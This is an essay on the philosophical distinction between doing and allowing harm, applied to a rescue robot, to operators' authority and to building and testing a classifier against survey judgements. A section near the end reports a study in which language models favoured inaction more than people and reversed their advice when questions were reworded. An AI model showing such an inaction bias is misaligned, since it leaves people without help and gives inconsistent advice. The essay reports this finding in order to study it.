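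One argument for treating withholding and withdrawing aid alike applies even if only withholding counts as allowing harm. Persson and Savulescu hold that disconnecting a patient causes his death, but they think it absurd to claim that doctors may never withdraw aid they were permitted not to supply in the first place. They think calling the withdrawal "letting die" hides a problem, because if the judges in the Bland case had recognised that removing the feeding tube caused Bland's death, they would have had to explain how this differed from the active euthanasia that the law forbids.

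The pump robot's scores suggest a practical argument for the same conclusion. If stopping a treatment counts as killing, doctors have a reason not to try it on a patient whose chances are poor, because they may not be allowed to stop if it fails. Some patients who would have recovered then go untreated. Hospitals might also prefer treatments that need constant renewal. A nurse who ventilates a patient by squeezing a bag, and stops, resembles the robot in version A. A hospital could put a mechanical ventilator in the same category by fitting a timer that turned it off each day unless a doctor restarted it. If a timer can turn a forbidden killing into a permitted letting die without changing the patient, the prognosis or the doctor's reasons, it is hard to believe that the difference matters so much.

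A defender of the difference can reply that connecting a patient to a ventilator changes what the patient is entitled to. If the hospital has allocated the ventilator to him, a doctor who removes it without authority does harm on Woollard's rule, like the jumper's enemy. The case is less clear if the hospital itself withdraws the allocation, as the fire brigade withdrew the protection of its net. Someone who thinks the allocation gave the patient a claim that the hospital can't cancel will say that the hospital does harm. That dispute is about what hospitals promise when they admit patients, and a rule for classifying doings and allowings can't settle it.

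The answer is clearer when a patient arrives with his own ventilator and the staff take it to use on someone else. They do harm on McMahan's rule because they didn't provide the ventilator, and on Woollard's because it belongs to the patient. A hospital's computer would need a record of who owns each ventilator to distinguish this case from moving one of the hospital's own.

Persson and Savulescu also use a medical case to attack the doctrine itself. A patient's body has adapted to a drug, so withdrawing it would kill him by shock at the moment when he would otherwise slip into his final coma. His life until then would be equally good either way. They think it would be unreasonable to forbid the withdrawal, and that doctors would have most reason to withdraw the drug if doing so made things even slightly better for him. They argue that such a small benefit could not be enough if killing were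 always harder to justify than letting die. Kamm can answer that this killing shares the morally important properties of letting die, since the patient loses only life that the treatment was giving him. Persson and Savulescu report that she does give such a killing practically the same moral weight as letting die by ending aid.

Consent also matters, although none of the labels includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Quinn's account, the right against harm has to include the words "unless one wishes to be harmed", because it exists to give people a say over their own bodies. A patient who asks the doctor to switch off the ventilator is exercising that say, so the doctor needn't show that switching it off merely allows harm. A planner could store consent next to the record of the aid and check it when deciding what it may do, without changing how the act is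 classified.

### When the helper is a machine

In versions A, B and D of the pump case, the pump is the robot's own, but a robot probably owns nothing. Its pump, battery and arm belong to a company or a rescue service, which I'll call the operator. This matters because part of the justification for allowing people to let harm happen is that it protects their control over their own bodies and belongings.

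In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard sorts defences of the doctrine of doing and allowing by whether they focus on the victim or the agent. Foot and Quinn give victim-centred defences based on the victim's rights. Samuel Scheffler gives an agent-centred one, arguing that people need the distinction to understand themselves as agents subject to moral requirements. Woollard's own defence combines the two approaches, with a constraint on doing harm that protects the victim and a permission to allow harm that protects the agent.

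The two parts may not both apply to machines. Someone run over by a driverless car has the same claim to his body as someone run over by a human driver. Kamm (2020) made a similar point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, so reasons based on that status arguably apply to both. Reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. If so, the robot would still be forbidden to flood the shaft, but it couldn't justify stopping on the grounds that it was tired of pumping or had plans of its own. The operator's costs and the needs of other people in danger would still count.

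Replacing "robot" with "operator" in the owner entry also changes the verdicts. If the operator orders the robot to recover the pump in version B, the robot acts for the provider and the owner, so it allows the death under both barrier rules. If the robot removes the pump on its own initiative, against the operator's wishes, it is like the enemy who moves the fire brigade's net. It then does harm under McMahan's rule because it isn't acting for the provider, and under Woollard's because it removes protection that a third party has authorised. The pump, the switch and the movement are the same in both cases.

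The classification of version A could change as well. A person who stops pumping withholds her own labour, but the robot's arm belongs to the operator, who has authorised its use to keep the worker alive. If we count the moving arm as part of the barrier, Woollard's rule seems to imply that a robot that stops without authority does harm. Someone could resist this by treating the arm as the robot's body when applying the rule. The other tests classified version A as allowing harm regardless of who owns the arm, so whether Woollard's rule agrees with them depends on whether we treat the arm as the robot's body or as part of the barrier.

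Operators rarely order each step, so the record needs to show what they authorised in advance. If a programmer writes a rule that the robot should leave one worker when it can save two others, we could treat a withdrawal under that rule as the operator's decision. But if the robot learned from examples to abandon workers in certain conditions, and nobody intended or noticed this, it isn't clear that anybody authorised it. Designers who give a robot an article about causing and allowing harm would also have to say who owns the aid and who may withdraw it.

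We also have to ask what the humans behind the machine do or allow. Quinn's case of the train suggests that people do harm through an object if they control it and intend its harmful action. Woollard argues that this combination is neither sufficient nor necessary. If I could stop a log rolling towards my enemy but let it hit him because I want him hurt, I still only allow the harm. If my car skids towards a pedestrian and I am too distracted or frightened to swerve, I do harm even though I neither intend it nor move, because we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

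Nobody has quite this relationship with a driverless car, or with the robot at the pump. Suppose the operator's supervisor watches the robot switch off the pump and could override it, but doesn't. She does harm if we identify her with the robot, but allows it if we treat the robot more like the log. Woollard thinks there may be no single correct answer yet, and that we may need conventions about when somebody counts as doing what a machine does, which could depend on how manufacturers build the machines. Woollard discusses Sven Nyholm's proposal that we should think of a machine as collaborating with people under their supervision when they can still adjust its settings and switch it off.

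Another option is to treat the machine as an agent in its own right. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that it isn't one, because acting for a reason requires attitudes such as belief and desire, and these require a kind of consciousness that machines lack, at least for now. They place autonomous machines closer to earthquakes than to people. If only outcomes matter in judging a machine, the best machine would produce the best outcomes, so it would take the pump from one worker whenever it could save two others. But they don't immediately conclude that we should build it, since designing a machine that will kill somebody seems hardly less wrong than killing her oneself. Christian List, by contrast, thinks driverless cars can have beliefs and desires, and could be designed to be morally responsible.

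Woollard argues that the constraint against doing harm could apply to machines even if they aren't really agents. It doesn't cover trees or rain clouds because a claim against a cloud would be meaningless, and a claim that other people protect us from clouds would give us authority over their bodies and belongings. Extending it to driverless cars raises neither problem. She compares this extension to how we treat ordinary cars, where we already accept that a driver can do harm without moving her body.

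She rejects the simpler view that the constraint doesn't apply to machines at all. In her example, a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the delay will kill the passenger, and if it continues, it will run over the pedestrian. Without the constraint, the car would only have to weigh one death against the other. In the corresponding case for the pump robot, a second worker will drown unless the robot fetches the first worker's own pump. Either way, one worker drowns, but only the first would lose something that was already his.

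## Checking a classification against people's judgements

To check whether a chosen test gives the right answers, a builder can ask people to label a set of cases as doing or allowing harm and count how often the program agrees. Philosophers already do this on a small scale when they reject an account because it gives the wrong answer about Franz or the jumper's enemy. A survey replaces one philosopher's judgement with the judgements of many people who have no account to defend.

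How much agreement with people's judgements matters depends on what ordinary usage is evidence of. Bennett, whom Barry and colleagues quote on this point, saw three possibilities. The everyday use of "doing" and "allowing" might be a jumble that resists analysis, it might express one simple distinction, or people might be guided by simple distinctions but sometimes misapply them because something distorts their judgement. He explained the dust case in the third way, since he thought people wrongly infer allowing from stillness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that his distinction might not match everyday speech exactly. On this view, usage is evidence of the distinction but doesn't define it, so a majority of survey participants can be wrong, but anyone who says they are wrong needs to explain the mistake.

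### Four carts and two kinds of John

Barry and colleagues ran three experiments on variants of Bennett's vehicle stories. Each experiment had 240 American participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of eight stories, so 30 people judged each one. In every story, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John pushes the cart (*Push*), fails to put a rock in its way (*Stayback*), removes a rock that would have stopped it (*Remove*, which is Kick with a victim), or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way (*Interpose*). Each of these four cases has one version in which John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily behave differently, and another in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

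The first group had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second group could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Story | "Doing", out of two labels | Doing / allowing / enabling, out of three labels | John should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, John knows | 83% | 80 / 7 / 13% | 6.2 |
| Push, John doesn't know | 57% | 33 / 13 / 53% | 4.9 |
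| Stayback, knows | 10% | 3 / 77 / 20% | 4.3 |
| Stayback, doesn't know | 7% | 3 / 80 / 17% | 2.6 |
| Interpose, knows | 60% | 33 / 13 / 53% | 6.0 |
| Interpose, doesn't know | 40% | 7 / 17 / 77% | 2.6 |
| Remove, knows | 63% | 33 / 30 / 37% | 5.9 |
| Remove, doesn't know | 20% | 13 / 23 / 63% | 2.5 |

When people had two labels to choose from, 63% said that John did harm by removing the rock if he knew about Tom, and 20% said so if he didn't. The rock, the cart and John's movements are the same in both versions. None of the tests depends on what John knows, so none can match the majority in both versions.

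We can use these percentages to work out the highest score a classifier could get. A classifier that ignores John's knowledge has to give both versions of a story the same label, so it can agree with at most 162 of the 240 answers (68%). It reaches that score by calling Push a doing and Stayback and Remove allowings, as Foot's grouping does. Interpose divides people equally, so either label gives the same score. Bennett's test, which makes Remove a doing, agrees with 152 answers (63%). The two accounts disagree about every removal of a barrier, but their scores differ by ten answers. A classifier that took account of John's knowledge could agree with at most 176 answers (73%), because people who read the same story disagreed with each other.

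The samples are also small for settling close cases. In the version where John knows, 19 of 30 people said he did harm by removing the rock, and the margin of error for a sample of that size is about 17 percentage points either way.

Barry and colleagues conclude that people distinguish three classes, not two, so none of Bennett's three possibilities holds. When participants could choose "enabling", it was the most popular label for Interpose and Remove, though only by one answer for Remove when John knew about Tom. But 53% also chose it for Push when John didn't know about Tom, even though the process from the push to the injury is complete on Barry and Øverland's theory. Some participants seem to have used "enabling" as a milder word for harming someone without being at fault. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people want a third label than that they use it for incomplete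 processes.

The compensation ratings are more informative. If John knew, people thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and less for leaving the cart alone. If he didn't know, removing the rock was rated like leaving the cart alone, but pushing the cart still got 4.9. Blame can't explain why unwitting pushing and unwitting removal were rated differently, since John wasn't at fault for either. So people seem to care about something in the structure of the cases, and when John is innocent they draw the line where Foot did.

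### Moral verdicts in the labels

The effect of John's knowledge is consistent with earlier findings. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reported two experiments in which people were more likely to describe morally bad behaviour as doing something than as allowing it. The cart experiments changed both what John knew and how blameworthy he was, so they can't show which of the two changed people's labels. Barry and colleagues acknowledge that what John could foresee may have produced the effect by itself.

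In 2020, Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues asked people to describe what doctors did in three end-of-life cases. If the patient wanted to die, people tended to treat the illness as the cause of death and to say the doctor allowed the patient's life to end. If the patient didn't want to die, they tended to say the doctor ended it. The patient's wishes had this effect whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave a lethal injection. This is a bigger problem for a test than the division over Remove, because Foot, Quinn, Bennett and Woollard disagree about unplugging a ventilator, but on all their accounts a lethal injection is a doing, whatever the patient wants.

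People's moral attitudes, as well as the details of the case, affect their judgements of what caused a death. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* describes cases in which a surgeon removes organs from a patient after a car accident. Participants with less favourable attitudes to euthanasia were more likely to attribute the death to both the surgeon and the accident. Those with more favourable attitudes to organ donation were more likely to blame the accident alone. These effects were small, accounting for about 3% and 4% of the variation in answers. Two groups of labellers with different views on euthanasia would therefore produce slightly different training data from the same cases.

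Influence also runs in the opposite direction. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgement mainly by changing what people see as the cause of a harm. If both findings are right, people's moral verdicts and causal descriptions influence each other, and we can't tell which came first from a survey that asks for both at once.

Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They infer that people don't base the moral judgement on the classification. The result also poses a problem for a builder, because none of the philosophical tests depends on the order of an act's good and bad effects.

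A tester should not use ratings of wrongness in place of labels, because people can judge doing harm and allowing it to be equally wrong. In the best-known example, from James Rachels (1975), Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people find it hard to see Jones as any better than Smith, even though Smith clearly killed his cousin and Jones let his die. Equal ratings also don't show that the distinction never matters, since it may affect how easily an act can be justified. Quinn pointed out that the police need less justification to enter than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad.

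### Leaving the verdict out or building it in

There are two ways to interpret the influence of moral judgement. One is that people are trying to describe what happened, but their disapproval distorts the description. This fits Bennett's third possibility, and a test that ignores disapproval would then classify cases better than people whose answers differ from its results. The other is that moral appraisal is part of the ordinary concepts of doing and allowing, in which case a non-moral test such as Bennett's leaves out part of their meaning. Cushman and colleagues lean towards the second interpretation because they see their result as another case of moral appraisal shaping an everyday concept, as it does with causation and intentional action.

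The cart experiments can't distinguish between these interpretations, because each participant saw only one story. Someone who labelled the unwitting John's conduct "allowing" never had to label the conduct of a John who knew. A better design would show people both versions and ask whether they stand by different labels for the same movements. If most changed one label to match the other, that would suggest the original difference was a distortion that they themselves reject.

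Training a classifier on people's labels would build their moral verdicts into the classification. Suppose the robot in version B of the pump case switches off its pump to save two workers in another shaft, and in a second story switches it off for no reason. If labellers say that it let the worker die in the first story and killed him in the second, a classifier trained on their answers will learn to do the same. The planner with penalties of 10 and 100 points would then lose only 10 in the first story, because people already thought the withdrawal was justified. But the classification was supposed to determine how much justification a withdrawal requires. Persson and Savulescu accused McMahan of the same circularity, and here it would come in through the training data without being stated anywhere.

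It is better to separate the moral facts that might belong in the distinction from those that surely don't than to remove every moral feature from the cases. Labels for Bennett's empty vehicles wouldn't help a builder who agrees with Woollard that it matters whose barrier an agent removes. A survey about the pump could vary who owns it and, independently, whether the robot has a good reason to switch it off. If the labels changed with the owner and not with the reason, this would support Woollard's account. If they changed with the reason, they would be unsuitable for training. If neither made a difference, the builder could ignore ownership and would have to choose between Foot and Bennett by which label people gave.

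Courts are another source of labels, but they have the same problem. *Killing and letting die* notes that the Bland judgment protected doctors from liability for homicide by calling the withdrawal of treatment an omission. A program trained on legal decisions would learn partly from judges' views about who should be held criminally liable.

### Colombo's heuristic

Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, accepts that our classifications depend on expectations and norms, and tries to explain why we make them anyway. She proposes that the distinction is a moral heuristic that lets people judge quickly without working through everything that matters. Conduct that we classify as doing harm usually has features that make it worse, such as an intention to harm, the breach of a norm or a high probability of serious consequences. On her view, the distinction is therefore useful in ordinary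 cases, although it has no moral weight in itself.

She makes the idea precise with a causal model from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Each variable has a *default* value, roughly the value we would expect if nothing intervened, and any other value is *deviant*. The network connecting an agent's conduct to a harm consists of all the variables on the paths between them. The network is self-contained if, with everything outside it left as it actually was, each variable in it would take its default value whenever the network variables that feed into it took theirs. If the harm depends on the agent's conduct, the agent does the harm when the network is self-contained and allows it when the network is not.

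In Colombo's example, Alice poisons a man's drink, and his bodyguard has the antidote but doesn't give it to him. By default, nobody poisons drinks, nobody administers antidotes and the man stays alive. If Alice's conduct had taken its default value, the man would have lived, so her network is self-contained and she does the harm. The bodyguard's conduct took its default value, and the man died because of the poison, which is outside the bodyguard's network. So the bodyguard allows the death.

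Under the same definition, Push is a doing and Stayback is an allowing. The result for Kick depends on what we take to be normal for the rock. If the rock is part of the landscape and lies in the vehicle's path by default, then the default is that Agent doesn't kick the rock, the rock stays there and the vehicle stops. The network is self-contained, and Agent does the damage. If the default is an open slope, the rock's being in the way is a deviation that nothing in the network explains, so the network is not self-contained and Agent allows the crash.

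The same is true of the pump. If we expect an installed pump to keep running, a robot that switches it off does harm. If we regard a shaft without a pump as normal, the robot allows the death. Even version A, which counts as allowing harm under every other test, counts as doing harm if the robot's pumping is the default, perhaps because it has gone on for hours and the worker relies on it. So this account doesn't settle how to classify any version until someone supplies the defaults. Colombo regards this as an advantage because it explains why people disagree. They may agree about the equations but have different expectations about what happens, or ought to happen, next.

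Colombo's account also explains why wording can change a classification. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they said 400 people would die under it, only 22% preferred it. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz suggested that the first wording makes people see the 400 deaths as allowed, while the second makes them see the deaths as something the programme does. On Colombo's account, each wording suggests a different normal course of events.

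Kamm replied that wording can't be the whole explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of her case, someone is driving five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. This seems impermissible, although all six stand to lose lives they now have. Kamm also thought that the right baseline for doing and allowing is almost always what would happen if the agent didn't intervene, however the case is described. Colombo objected in 2018 that this assumes one particular account of the distinction, the comparison with a passive agent. The objection seems right, and it applies to a program too, because a program needs a baseline before it can identify which description is misleading.

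Colombo thinks that the heuristic is least reliable in cases that are unfamiliar or underdescribed, or that set strong norms against each other. Colombo adds in the thesis that there may not always be a fact of the matter about where to draw the line. If so, a classifier needs a way to return no verdict, and a tester shouldn't count the lack of a verdict as an error when people are evenly divided on the case. A robot withdrawing its own pump is likely to be such a case, because few people have settled expectations about what robots owe miners.

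The heuristic view also gives a builder a reason to leave out the distinction between doing and allowing harm. People in a hurry may judge by whether someone did the harm instead of working out how probable the harm was, what he intended and which norms he broke. A planner that already represents these three factors separately would count them twice if it also penalised doing harm. Woollard would reply that the extra penalty represents a further factor, the victim's authority over what belongs to him. Whether to keep the penalty therefore depends on whether her argument about belonging succeeds, and surveys can't show that.

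### Asking a language model

A builder might ask a language model for labels instead of paying people. The relevant research so far mostly concerns omission bias, which Barry and colleagues describe as a preference for harms caused by omissions over equal or lesser harms caused by acts. (Calling it a bias assumes that the preference is mistaken, which defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would deny, at least where the omission is an allowing.)

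*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where breaking a moral rule would have led to a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. Comparisons of models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot suggested that this training was the likely source of both tendencies.

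Developers have since replaced these models. The training that seems responsible changes from one release to the next, so newer models may or may not have the same tendencies. A builder can check by asking a model whether the robot should switch off the pump and, in a separate conversation, whether it should leave the pump running. If the model answers "no" to both, its answers depend on how the question is worded. To check labels in the same way, the builder should ask whether the robot did harm and, separately, whether it merely allowed it.

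Even a model without these tendencies would be a doubtful judge. Its training text includes many human descriptions of killing and letting die, so it has probably learned to mix description with blame, as the surveys found people do. If so, agreement between the model and a survey would not be independent evidence that either is right.

### Test cases

Some checks don't depend on people's judgements. A classifier should give the same answer when the modeller relabels a variable's values so that 0 becomes 1, lists 20 ways of pressing a switch instead of one, or adds harmless actions to the robot's list. A classifier that treats a value of 0 in a causal model as an omission fails the first check, and one that counts a planner's actions fails the other two. These failures are more serious than disagreement with a survey, because both descriptions are of the same situation.

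The expected answers below for the remaining checks are the ones philosophers usually give. Hardly anyone disputes the first five. The answers about Hospital, the gift and the boulder are more open to dispute, so a builder should give them less weight.

| Case | Expected answer | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The king refuses his brother food | allowing | the baseline on which the agent never existed |
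| Franz tortures a man whom Hans would otherwise have tortured | doing | baselines that remove the agent and leave others acting; the do-no-harm rule of Lindner and colleagues |
| Sassan shoots Victor, and Baxter would have fired at the same instant | doing | Bennett's counting test |
| Henry waves his arm and sets off the motion detector | doing | the counting test |
| A murderer fires an ordinary gun | doing | accounts that require a transfer of energy to the victim; Woollard's 2008 rule, if the gun is the murderer's own |
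| The helpful neighbour leaves and the furnace goes out | allowing | Woollard's account, if presuppositions are predictions |
| The enemy pulls away the fire brigade's net | doing | Foot, on the usual reading, and Rickless |
| The owner of the trapdoor hangs an innocent man | doing | McMahan's rule; Woollard's 2008 rule |
| The doctor in Hospital moves the respirator to save five | allowing | Quinn; Bennett; the passive baseline at the moment of withdrawal |
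| A passer-by gives someone a net and takes it back before he jumps | doing | McMahan's rule |
| The hiker rolls her boulder out of the river bank | doing | Woollard's 2015 rule |
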